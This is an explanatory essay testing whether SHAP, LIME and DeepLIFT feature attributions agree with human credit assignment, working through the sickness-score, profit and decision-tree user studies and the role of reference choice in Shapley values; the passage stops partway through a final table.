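# Whether SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT explanations agree with people who understand the model

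## What feature attributions are and what was claimed about them

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's inputs, called features, a number for its share in that output. A feature might be "fever" or one pixel. SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT are three methods for computing these numbers, and they can give different numbers for the same output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and reported that its numbers are closer than those of LIME and DeepLIFT to the credit people assign when they understand a simple model.

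People want attributions because most models in use are too large to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. Attributions for the classifier showed, as the accuracy figure alone could not, that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

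Two attribution methods can disagree about the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order. Choosing between methods requires something to check them against, and Lundberg and Lee used people's explanations.

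### A score where the answer is obvious

A model, for present purposes, is a function: features go in and one number comes out. That number is the prediction. Take a made-up model of monthly rent with two features, size in square metres and floor:

rent = 200 + 10 × size + 20 × floor

For a flat of 60 square metres on the fifth floor, the model predicts 900. Multiplying the weight for size by its value attributes 10 × 60 = 600 of that to size. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this method implicitly compares the flat with one of zero size. A typical flat makes a more sensible comparison. Suppose a typical flat is 50 square metres and on the second floor, so the model predicts 740. The prediction for the first flat is 160 higher. Ten extra square metres at 10 each account for 100 of the difference, and three extra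 floors at 20 each account for the other 60.

So the attribution of a feature in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the reference, where the reference is the input that the comparison starts from. Lundberg and Lee derive the same rule for SHAP, with the average of each feature as the reference and on the assumption that the features are independent. (They print the intercept as the starting value, which is a slip unless the weighted averages happen to sum to zero. The starting value has to be the model's output at the averages, or the numbers do not add up.)

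These attributions describe only the model. Whether a landlord who gained ten square metres by moving a wall could really charge 100 more depends on the housing market, and Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing the model with the market is a major source of misreadings.

### When two features act together

Now suppose the model also adds 2 for every square metre above 50 on every floor above the second, because large flats high up fetch a premium. There are four ways to combine the two flats' values:

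| Size | Floor | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 740 |
| 60 | 2 | 840 |
| 50 | 5 | 800 |
| 60 | 5 | 960 |

Changing only the size adds 100 and changing only the floor adds 60, but changing both adds 220. The extra 60 comes from the combination and is called an interaction. Crediting each feature with what it adds alone to the typical flat leaves out this 60. Crediting each feature with the amount lost when it is removed from the actual flat gives size 160 and floor 120, which counts the 60 twice. For the credits to sum to 220, the 60 must be allocated between size and floor, and the table doesn't determine how.

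Attribution methods differ largely in how they divide joint effects among features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows that fourteen methods can all be written as ways of sharing out the effects features have by themselves and the effects they have jointly. In its example, a model recognises a study room by adding 3 to its output if there is a book and another 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all there. The Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, gives the book 3 plus a third of the joint 2. A method that hides one object at a time gives the book the whole 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each, so the credit adds up to 9 for an output of 5.

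Deng and colleagues propose three conditions for a faithful division: a feature keeps all of its own effect, joint effects go only to the features involved, and they go to those features in full. The third condition rules out the 9. But the conditions don't specify what share of a joint effect each feature should get, so in the rent example a split of 130 and 90 and a lopsided split of 160 and 60 would both satisfy them.

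The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the features involved. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) express this as a formula in which a feature's Shapley value is the sum of all the effects it takes part in, each divided by the number of features taking part. This gives 130 to size and 90 to floor. Enouen and Liu stress that the result no longer shows there was an interaction. For example, the linear model rent = 30 + 13 × size + 30 × floor makes the same predictions for both flats and gets the same attributions, although it contains no premium for large flats on high floors.

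### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee noticed that several methods, LIME and DeepLIFT among them, produce explanations of one mathematical shape. They define an additive attribution as a small model of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ

Here each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a base value, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The formula adds the attributions of the features that are present to the base value. In the rent example, φ₀ is 740, and the equal split sets the two attributions to 130 and 90.

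This explanation gives 960 when both features are present and 740 when both are absent, which matches the model. It gives 870 when only the size is present and 830 when only the floor is present, but the model gives 840 and 800. No additive explanation could match all four outputs, because adding a fixed number for each feature can't represent an interaction between them. The method determines which outputs the explanation gets wrong. Lundberg and Lee require that the base value and the attributions sum to the model's output for the prediction being explained, so the error can't fall there. They call this local accuracy.

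If features don't interact, all three methods score each feature as its weight times its distance from the reference value, provided they use the same reference and LIME fits its linear model without a penalty that shrinks the weights. Comparing the methods is therefore interesting only on models where features interact, as they do in both of the small problems in the 2017 study.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

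The additive form needs to know what the model does when a feature is absent, and most models cannot answer that. A rent model with no value for the floor returns no rent. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, a 2023 paper on methods that work by removing features, lists the usual conventions for getting round this:

- Put in a fixed value from a chosen reference input, as with the typical flat above.
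- Average the model's output over values drawn from the data, ignoring the features that are present (the marginal convention).
- Average over values drawn from the data among cases that share the present features (the conditional convention).

In each case, the absent feature is replaced using a reference, which can be one input or a set of inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found 26 methods that simulate removing features and differ, among other things, in how they do so. For example, LIME replaces patches of an image with a default value, while SHAP averages the model's output over possible values of the missing feature.

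The choice of reference can change the attributions even for a linear model. Chen and colleagues use an all-zeros reference to explain a linear model's output for a man, based on his height, weight and gender. Gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model are equivalent. Using the average person as the reference removes the discrepancy, but it means comparing everyone with somebody who is half male and half female.

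Averaging over data requires choosing whether to account for how features are related (the conditional convention) or ignore it (the marginal convention). Suppose large flats tend to be on high floors. Under the conditional convention, learning that a flat is large raises the expected floor, so size gets some of the credit for floor height. Chen and colleagues note that credit can spread this way even to features the model does not use. The marginal convention prevents this, but the model then has to price combinations of features that may never occur. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional convention and suggested the marginal one as an approximation, because conditional averages are hard to compute. The two agree if the features are independent.

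Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report the reference along with the numbers. Choosing a reference is easier for yes-or-no features, since a symptom such as fever has an obvious off state. This makes such features convenient for testing methods on people.

### The three methods and the claim

**LIME** makes many copies of an input with some features switched off and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions.

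*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents **DeepLIFT**, a method designed for neural networks. It takes the difference between the network's output and its output at a reference input, and passes that difference back, layer by layer, to the inputs. The user chooses the reference based on what they want to compare against. For images of handwritten digits, it might be an empty background.

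**SHAP** treats features as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the model's expected output given the features known so far. It assigns each feature its Shapley value, the average change in the payoff when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a theorem. They show that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with local accuracy and two other properties: features missing from the input get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They call the last property consistency. The theorem is a reason to use SHAP only for someone who already wants these properties. Lundberg and Lee ran their user studies "to validate the importance" of the theorem.

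"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" compared the output of SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT with people's answers to two small credit-sharing problems. It found "much stronger agreement between human explanations and SHAP than with other methods". The paper states its assumption that "good model explanations should be consistent with explanations from humans who understand that model".

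### Matching people, matching the model, helping someone

An attribution method's explanations can match what people would say, match the model, or be useful to the people who receive them. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the standard terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation of the rent model that credited a pleasant neighbourhood would be plausible to most tenants but unfaithful, because neighbourhood is not one of the model's inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending and take it for the model's real reasoning. They also cite Lundberg and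 Lee's paper as one that does not clearly distinguish the two properties.

Researchers now often measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tests faithfulness without human judgement, by masking the words that an explanation ranks highest and tracking how the prediction changes. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) scores plausibility by how much attributions, including SHAP's, overlap with the words that people marked as reasons.

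The 2017 study tested plausibility in a fairly narrow sense, by comparing numbers that people came up with themselves to numbers from the methods. It is evidence about faithfulness only under the stated assumption that people who understand a model divide the credit correctly, so a method that matches them also matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept this reasoning, since they hold that human judgement measures only plausibility.

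An explanation can be useful without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Testing whether an explanation helps requires giving people a task and seeing whether they do it better with the explanation. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in their review *Interpretability and Explainability*, suggest that the strongest evidence comes from experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, with simplified tasks for lay people as a weaker substitute. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simplified test for LIME, in which people recruited online used explanations to pick the better of two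 text classifiers. Lundberg and Lee's participants assigned credit but did not use an explanation to make a decision, so their answers cannot show whether SHAP would have helped them.

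## How people were asked to assign credit, and what they answered

The claim that SHAP agrees with people is based on answers from three studies, which SHAP's developers ran in 2017, 2018 and 2019. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Fewer than 150 people took part in total, and every problem was small enough to explain in a few sentences.

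### A sickness score

Lundberg and Lee gave 30 people a rule for scoring how sick a patient is. A patient with only a fever or only a cough scores 5, one with both scores 2, and one with neither scores 0. Participants had to assign credit for the score of a patient with both symptoms.

The rule makes little medical sense, but it produces a severe interaction. A cough adds 5 to the score of a healthy patient but subtracts 3 from the score of a patient who already has a fever. Each symptom could reasonably be credited with 5, its effect alone, or with −3, its effect when added to the other. SHAP averages the two and gives each symptom 1, and only these credits add up to the score of 2 for a patient with both symptoms.

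Lundberg and Lee published the most common answer as bars in a chart. They don't state the bars' values in the text, or how many of the 30 people gave that answer. Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Boxes with a SMILE*, describe the human answer as positive for fever and cough and zero for congestion, a third symptom that doesn't affect the score. In their comparison, LIME's values were negative for fever and cough, and slightly negative for congestion. If the human answer also gave fever and cough equal credit adding up to 2, it was 1 for each, the same as SHAP's.

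Even an exact match between SHAP and the human answers would be weak evidence about how people think, because someone who understood only that the score is 2 and that two symptoms matter would halve the score and agree with SHAP. LIME's negative values for fever and cough differ from the human answer, but their sign is consistent with the fact that removing either symptom would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5.

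Aslansefat and colleagues write that they "reproduced the experiment" of 2017, but they describe no new participants and label their chart as adapted from the 2017 paper, so the human answers are almost certainly those of the original 30 people. They added their own method, SMILE, a variant of LIME that compares clusters of samples instead of single points. Like SHAP, SMILE gave positive values for fever and cough and zero for congestion. But Aslansefat and colleagues discuss only the signs of the values, not their sizes, which is a looser standard of agreement than the original question called for. They justify the comparison by appealing to people with expert knowledge, such as a doctor reading a scan, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe their participants as "random individuals".

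### A profit set by the best of three

For their other problem, Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a short story about three men who made a profit based on the highest score any of them got. One man got 5 questions right, another got 4 and the last got none, so the profit was $5. Participants divided the credit for the profit among the men.

The story uses the same function as max pooling, a step that neural networks for processing images often contain. Max pooling passes on the largest of several numbers and drops the rest. Lundberg and Lee describe it as an open problem for DeepLIFT and chose the story partly because DeepLIFT can handle a function of this kind. The sickness score has no DeepLIFT result, and neither later study included the method. These studies therefore compare DeepLIFT with people on only one question, about a function where DeepLIFT's treatment was already in doubt.

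The question is a good one, though, because several sensible rules give different answers to it:

| Rule | Man who scored 5 | Man who scored 4 | Man who scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best man takes everything | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Each man gets what the profit would lose without him | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares | $1.67 | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Shares in proportion to scores | $2.78 | $2.22 | $0 |
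| SHAP | $3.00 | $2.00 | $0 |

Equal shares match SHAP's answer for the sickness score but not for the profit. To agree with SHAP, participants have to give $2 to a man whose absence would have left the profit unchanged. Lundberg and Lee again report only the most common answer, which they found to be much closer to SHAP than to the other methods.

That is the most informative human result in the 2017 paper, but a participant who divided the $5 in proportion to the scores and rounded to whole dollars would also write 3, 2 and 0. Proportional sharing doesn't require thinking about what happens when one man joins another, which is the basis of the Shapley value. Scores of 10 and 4 would have separated the two rules, since SHAP would give $8 and $2 while proportional shares would round to $7 and $3. Because the story is about men and money, participants may also have answered partly according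 to what seemed fair.

### A tree for disease risk

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) turned to decision trees in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, and the number at the end of the path it follows is the prediction. The main alternative to SHAP in the paper was the Saabas method, the only method they knew of that was designed to explain individual tree predictions. The Saabas method follows an input down the tree, measures how much each test result changes the model's average output, and credits that change to the feature tested.

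The tree in the study gives a disease risk of 80 to a person with both a fever and a cough, and a risk of 0 to everybody else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. The tree splits on fever first. Learning that a person has a fever raises the average from 20 to 40, and learning that the person also has a cough raises it from 40 to 80. Saabas therefore gives fever 20 and cough 40. A tree that split on cough first would make the same predictions, but Saabas would give fever 40 and cough 20. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each symptom 30.

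Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed this tree to 34 people, told them that a person with both symptoms had gone from a prior risk of 20 to a risk of 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as Saabas does. Unlike the 2017 paper, this one charts the other answers as well as the most common one.

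Some people gave fever more credit than cough, although the two play identical roles in what the tree predicts. Fever's place at the top of the tree may have made it look more important, or some people may have believed that fever is the more serious symptom and let that belief affect their answers. A second version of the tree with cough on top would have helped to tell these explanations apart. Either way, some people who could see the whole model apparently gave credit for something other than its behaviour.

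The researchers also had a harder question to hand. Their complaint against Saabas is that it violates consistency, one of the properties in the theorem behind SHAP. They demonstrate the fault with another tree, in which a cough adds 10 to the risk whether or not there is a fever. That tree asks about the cough first. For a person with both symptoms, the two methods give:

| Tree | Method | Fever | Cough |
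|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SHAP | 30 | 30 |
| Original | Saabas | 20 | 40 |
| Cough adds 10 | SHAP | 30 | 35 |
| Cough adds 10 | Saabas | 40 | 25 |

The cough matters more in the altered tree, but Saabas cuts its credit from 40 to 25. This serious fault is the main reason Lundberg and colleagues give for preferring SHAP. The user study did not test it, because participants saw only the original tree, so we don't know whether people would raise the cough's credit in the altered tree, or by as much as SHAP does. Participants could also reach 30 and 30 for the original tree by halving 60 without following the tree, whereas halving 65 would not give them SHAP's 30 and 35 for the altered tree.

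### Four trees and twelve answers

In the last study, from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), 33 people assigned credit in four small trees, with three cases for each tree. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues published the journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020.

The trees differ in how the symptoms combine. In the AND tree, fever and cough have a joint effect when both are present. An OR function has its effect when at least one symptom is present, and an XOR function when exactly one is. In the SUM tree, each symptom adds its own amount. SHAP's *experiments.py*, a code file that sets up the benchmark, labels the three cases for each tree 00, 01 and 11, for neither symptom, one symptom and both.

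The 2019 text defines OR in words that fit XOR, which would make two of the four trees the same in this respect. The wording is probably a mistake, because the benchmark code lists OR and XOR as separate scenarios, but the list has no point values to confirm this. The difference matters when both symptoms are present, because an OR effect then applies and an XOR effect does not.

For each of the twelve cases, the researchers took the most common allocation as the human consensus. They then scored each method by the sum of the absolute differences between its attributions and that consensus. With 30 and 30 as the consensus for the 2018 tree, SHAP would have an error of 0 and Saabas an error of 10 + 10 = 20. Unlike the earlier studies, this one uses the human answers as ground truth in a benchmark, so anyone can score a new method without surveying people again.

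The code lists ten methods for these cases. Five are based on Shapley values, and Saabas is the main rival designed to explain single predictions of trees. Two others, LIME and MAPLE, explain predictions with local linear models. The remaining two are a baseline of random attributions and "gain", which measures how much the tree's questions about each feature improve its fit. The 2019 benchmark therefore compares SHAP and LIME on more than the single sickness question, though most of the argument around it concerns trees and Saabas.

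Most of the twelve cases leave little to disagree about, so the test is less broad than their number suggests. If the reference is a patient with no symptoms, then another patient with no symptoms has no score to divide. In a patient with one symptom, that symptom gets the whole score under any method that has local accuracy and gives nothing to absent features. Both symptoms are present in the remaining four cases. One of these, SUM, has no interaction to share out. In the other three, the tree's logic treats fever and cough alike. If both symptoms also carry the same number of points, halving the score always gives SHAP's answer.

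Comparing a method's answers with people's on these cases can still expose real faults, such as crediting absent symptoms, assigning credits that don't sum correctly, or depending on the order of a tree's questions. But the cases can't distinguish the Shapley value from other rules that avoid the same faults. The profit story, with its unequal scores, is more useful for that than all twelve cases.

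### Asking for shares

Lundberg and Lee asked people to "assign credit for the output", and participants in the 2018 study had to apportion 60 points. People asked to divide a total in this way will normally give numbers that sum to it, a property called local accuracy. SHAP and DeepLIFT have this property by design, whereas LIME's coefficients need not add up to the output. The wording of the tasks therefore favoured SHAP and DeepLIFT over LIME.

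A different question about the same model can have a different correct answer. Suppose the 2018 study had asked how much lower the risk would be if the person had no cough. The tree's output would fall from 80 to 0, so the answer would be 80, and the same is true for fever. These answers add up to 160, so they don't work as a division of 60 points, but they correctly describe what removing each symptom does. Somebody who understood the tree perfectly would answer 80 to this question and might well answer 30 to the original one. The studies show that SHAP resembles people's answers when they have to share out a total, but not that people would choose to explain the model that way.

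In the 2018 and 2019 studies, participants could enter any numbers they liked, such as 80 and 80 or a negative number, and could leave part of the total unassigned. Even so, the most common answer in 2018 was to divide the 60 points equally. The form therefore did not force people's answers to add up, but the instruction could still influence them, because it named the total and told people to apportion it. Lundberg and Lee do not mention, in their account of the 2017 study, whether participants could enter any numbers there too.

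The problems also gave people the reference, or starting point. The 2018 participants, for example, were told that the risk started at 20 and ended at 80. In most real uses, somebody has to choose the starting point, and people's agreement with SHAP when given one is no evidence that they would have chosen the same one.

### Small models and the most common answer

Lundberg and Lee's assumption is about "humans who understand that model", so it is sensible to test it with tiny models, which are easy to understand. The researchers did not select the 2018 participants for expertise in machine learning, but understanding a tree with two questions takes almost none. With a larger model, people might disagree with a method only because they had misread the model.

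Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 paper describes a check that participants had understood the model. Asking them for its prediction in a case they had not seen would have been a simple one. The lack of a check matters most where SHAP's answer is an equal split, because somebody who was confused or in a hurry would probably also split the credit equally. The approach also does not extend to the models that people most want explained. No participant could fully understand a classifier with thousands of features, so the study cannot be repeated on one, and any conclusion about such models is an extrapolation from problems with two symptoms or three men.

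Using the most common answer creates another problem, because readers cannot tell from the 2017 text how many people gave it. In a group of 30, it could have been 25 people or 6. If it was 6, another sample of 30 could easily have produced a different most common answer. Numerical answers make this worse, because people who agree on the direction of a split can disagree on its size. Suppose 12 of 34 people answer 30 and 30, while the other 22 all favour fever but are spread across 35 and 25, 40 and 20, and 45 and 15. The equal split would be reported as the most common answer even though most people rejected it.

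The 2018 results favor SHAP more than that. Lundberg, Erion and Lee grouped the unequal answers by which symptom got more credit, and the equal split still had more supporters than either group. They don't report whether it had more than both groups combined.

The 2019 error measure does not capture this disagreement. Applied to the 2018 tree, it would give the same error, 20, to a method that assigned 40 to fever and 20 to cough as to Saabas, which assigns 20 to fever and 40 to cough. Yet more of the 2018 participants leaned towards fever than towards cough.

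## How SHAP reaches its answer, and why it matches people here

Both of the 2017 problems are small enough to solve by hand, and solving them shows that most of SHAP's agreement with people requires only a few assumptions.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in 1953 for games in which players earn a joint payoff. It needs a payoff function v, which gives the amount v(S) that any group S of players would earn without the others. With M players, the average of what player i adds over all orders of joining is

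φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in the group. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. (Lundberg and Lee print this formula correctly when they describe earlier methods, but the version in their theorem has the weights off by one and breaks down when every feature is present.)

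To apply the rule to the sickness score, take a patient with no symptoms as the reference, so that a symptom counts as absent until it joins. Fever then adds 5 if it joins first and takes the score from 5 to 2 if it joins second. Each order has a weight of one half, so fever gets

½ × 5 + ½ × (2 − 5) = 1

and the same sum gives cough 1.

In the profit story, an absent man earns nothing, and three men can join in six orders:

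| Order of joining (by score) | Man who scored 5 | Man who scored 4 | Man who scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 5, 0, 4 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 0, 5, 4 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 4, 5, 0 | $1 | $4 | $0 |
| 4, 0, 5 | $1 | $4 | $0 |
| 0, 4, 5 | $1 | $4 | $0 |
| Average | $3 | $2 | $0 |

A quicker way to get the same result is to consider who could have earned each dollar. Either of the top two men could have earned the first $4 without the other, so they split it, and only the best man could have earned the fifth dollar, so he keeps it. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for maximum functions also uses the sorted order of the scores, and it takes roughly M² steps instead of M × 2^M.

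Most models allow no such shortcut, and the number of groups doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of the groups. *Explainable AI for Trees* puts the processor time needed to do this accurately for a kidney-disease model with 333 features at almost two days. The models in the human studies had only two or three features that mattered, so exact answers were easy to get. People's agreement with SHAP on these models is therefore evidence about the formula, not about how good the estimates are on large models.

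### The theorem and what it leaves out

Lundberg and Lee justify the averaging with their uniqueness theorem. Besides local accuracy and missingness (no credit for features absent from the input), the theorem requires consistency, which compares two models, f and f′. If, for every group of other features, adding feature i changes the output of f′ by at least as much as it changes the output of f, then φᵢ must be at least as large for f′ as for f.

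SHAP's mathematics goes back to Peyton Young, who proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a similar set of axioms. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, list Young's axioms as efficiency (another name for local accuracy), monotonicity (consistency) and symmetry, which requires equal credit for two features that add the same amount to every group. The 2017 paper drops symmetry as redundant and adds missingness.

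The Shapley value is not the only rule that satisfies the three properties as worded in 2017, though. Another rule adds the features in the order of a fixed list and credits each with the change it makes. The credits sum to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more to every group. If the best man is first on the list, this rule gives him the whole $5. If the list is reversed, he gets $1 and the man who scored 4 gets $4. Credit should not depend on the order of a list, but excluding this rule requires symmetry or an equivalent condition.

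The Saabas method also adds features in a single order, and the same example shows that it is inconsistent because that order can change from one tree to another. *Explainable AI for Trees* attributes the inconsistency to the failure to average over all orders, but a single order is consistent as long as it stays the same. In the two disease-risk trees from 2018, if fever is added first both times, the cough's credit rises from 40 to 45 in the tree where cough matters more. If cough is added first both times, its credit rises from 20 to 25. Saabas lowers the credit from 40 to 25 because it takes its order from the tree, and the two trees have different orders. Averaging over all orders is one way to avoid this, and it also treats the features alike.

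### Most of the questions have only one sensible answer

Much weaker conditions than the theorem's are enough to produce SHAP's answer to nearly every question in the human studies. There are three of them:

1. The shares sum to the output.
2. Interchangeable features get equal shares.
3. Features that the model never uses get nothing.

In the sickness problem, congestion never affects the score, so it gets nothing. Fever and cough are interchangeable and have to share a total of 2, so they get 1 each. We can work this out without considering the order in which symptoms are added or comparing models.

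The twelve cases from 2019 work the same way. According to *Explainable AI for Trees*, fever and cough each add 2 points in all four trees, and the AND tree adds another 6 when both are present. Every patient in the study also has a headache, which none of the trees use. A patient with all three symptoms scores 10 in the AND tree. Compared with a reference patient who has no symptoms, fever and cough therefore get 5 each and the headache gets nothing. The confusion over how the paper defines OR does not affect the argument, because fever and cough are interchangeable under both OR and XOR.

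The paper reports that every method based on Shapley values agreed with the human consensus in all twelve cases. So the consensus answers must have been these or very close to them, which is decent evidence that people accept the three conditions when they have to share out a total. Many other rules meet the same conditions, including the three that the table compares with SHAP, so this isn't evidence for the Shapley value in particular. The arithmetic here follows from the rules that participants saw and doesn't appear in any of the studies.

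| Rule | Sickness score of 2 (fever, cough) | AND tree, score of 10 (fever, cough) | Profit of $5 (men who scored 5, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to what each adds alone | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 2.78, 2.22, 0 |
| In proportion to what removing each would change | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Equally among those that ever make a difference | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 2.50, 2.50, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 3, 2, 0 |

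These rival rules divide the profit in proportion to scores, give it all to the winner, or split it equally among the men who scored. They give the same answers as SHAP for the symptoms and for the 2018 disease-risk tree, where fever and cough are interchangeable too. People answered fifteen questions across the three studies, and for fourteen of them the three conditions alone are enough to work out SHAP's answer.

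### Why the profit problem is different

In the profit story, the three conditions give nothing to the man who scored 0, but they allow any division of the $5 between the other two men because those two are not interchangeable. Consistency, together with the other conditions, leaves only one possible division.

If the best man had answered only 4 questions correctly, the profit would be $4 and the top two men would be interchangeable, so they would get $2 each. When he gets a fifth question right, the second man still adds $4 if he joins before the best man and nothing if he joins after him. Because the second man's contributions have not changed, consistency prevents his credit from falling and, by the same comparison in reverse, from rising. He stays at $2, and the remaining $3 goes to the best man.

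Each rival rule changes the second man's share even though his contributions stay the same. Sharing in proportion to scores raises it from $2 to $2.22, and sharing equally among the scorers raises it to $2.50. Giving the winner everything cuts it to zero, assuming that tied winners split the money. A person who prefers $3 and $2 for SHAP's reasons has to think that a colleague's extra success should not change the second man's credit. Many people might disagree, because the profit is larger and they may feel that everyone who scored should share in the increase.

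Game theorists often derive the Shapley value from the additivity axiom instead of consistency. Additivity requires that when a payoff is the sum of two smaller payoffs, each player's credit is the sum of their credits for those two. The profit is the $4 that either top man could earn plus the $1 that only the best man could earn, so additivity gives the best man $2 + $1 and the other man $2 + $0. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The other two axioms are equal credit for interchangeable players and no credit for players who add nothing.

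So the only human evidence for the part of the theory distinctive to SHAP is the most common answer to one question, and that answer also fits proportional sharing rounded to whole dollars. A series of stories in which the best man's score rose from 4 while the other scores stayed the same would test directly whether people divide the money as SHAP does, because under SHAP the second man gets $2 every time.

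Testing models where equal shares look odd would also be useful. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Suppose there are two features with values 10 and 0.1, so the output is 1. Knowing either value alone leaves the expected output at 0, so the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, although one value is a hundred times the other. The features are interchangeable in the payoff function, but someone looking at the model might not see them that way.

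### The match depends on the reference

All the answers so far assume that an absent symptom means a healthy patient. SHAP's definition is broader: the base value is the model's expected output over a reference population, and some of that population may be ill. Suppose that fever and cough occur independently in the population, each with probability p. The chance of having exactly one symptom is 2p(1 − p), and the chance of having both is p². The base value is

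5 × 2p(1 − p) + 2 × p² = 10p − 8p²

Fever and cough are still interchangeable, so each gets half the difference between 2 and the base value. The figures below and the rival splits above are arithmetic, not results from the user studies.

| Probability of each symptom, p | Base value | Credit for fever and for cough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

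At p = 0.5, learning that the patient has a fever raises the expected score from 3 to 3.5, and then learning about the cough lowers it to 2. A symptom therefore adds 0.5 if it joins first and subtracts 1.5 if it joins second, so its average over the two orders is −0.5.

That answer is correct, since the patient's score of 2 is below the average of 3 and the symptoms account for the shortfall. But the participants apparently had a different question in mind, which was why the score is 2 and not 0. Kumar and colleagues object that an average output may not match any real case, so it can be a strange thing to compare somebody with. That is true here, since no patient can score 3.

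Lundberg and Lee do not state which reference they used for the sickness score, but credits of 1 and 1 require a healthy reference. *Explainable AI for Trees* states that it used a healthy population for its twelve cases. In its normal use on trees, however, the software in that paper averages over a tree's branches in proportion to how many data samples went down each one. Data from a clinic would include many sick people. If each symptom occurred independently in more than a quarter of the patients, but not in all of them, SHAP would give both fever and cough negative credit, whereas the participants gave both positive credit. SHAP's match with people therefore depends on using the same reference as they do.

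The profit story has the same problem. If the men were compared with three others who each answered 3 questions correctly, there would be $2 to explain. The highest scorer would get $1.50 and the second-highest $0.50. The ratio between their shares would change from 3:2 to 3:1, even though their scores and the profit rule stayed the same.

With some references, SHAP even gives different credit to features that the model treats identically. If half the population has a cough but only a tenth has a fever, fever gets −0.9 and cough gets 0.3. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard this kind of result as a failure of symmetry. In their example, a model adds two features, each either 1 or 2. When both are 2, the feature for which 2 is more common gets less credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable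 AI*, reply that this is reasonable, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual. That seems right if the question is why the output differs from the average, but someone who had seen only the rule for adding the features would have no reason to give them unequal credit.

### True to the model or true to the data

When features are related, choosing a population still leaves a choice between the conditional and marginal conventions. Researchers have long disagreed about which to use, and the uniqueness theorem cannot settle the dispute because it takes the payoff function as given. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" for this reason. The axioms guarantee sensible behaviour with respect to the payoff function, which can depend on a feature that the model ignores.

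Janzing and colleagues have the simplest example of this, which is easy to put in terms of symptoms. A model's output is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise, and it ignores coughs. In the population, half the people have both symptoms and the other half have neither. For a patient with both, the payoffs are:

| What is known | Conditional payoff | Marginal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
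| Fever | 1 | 1 |
| Cough | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

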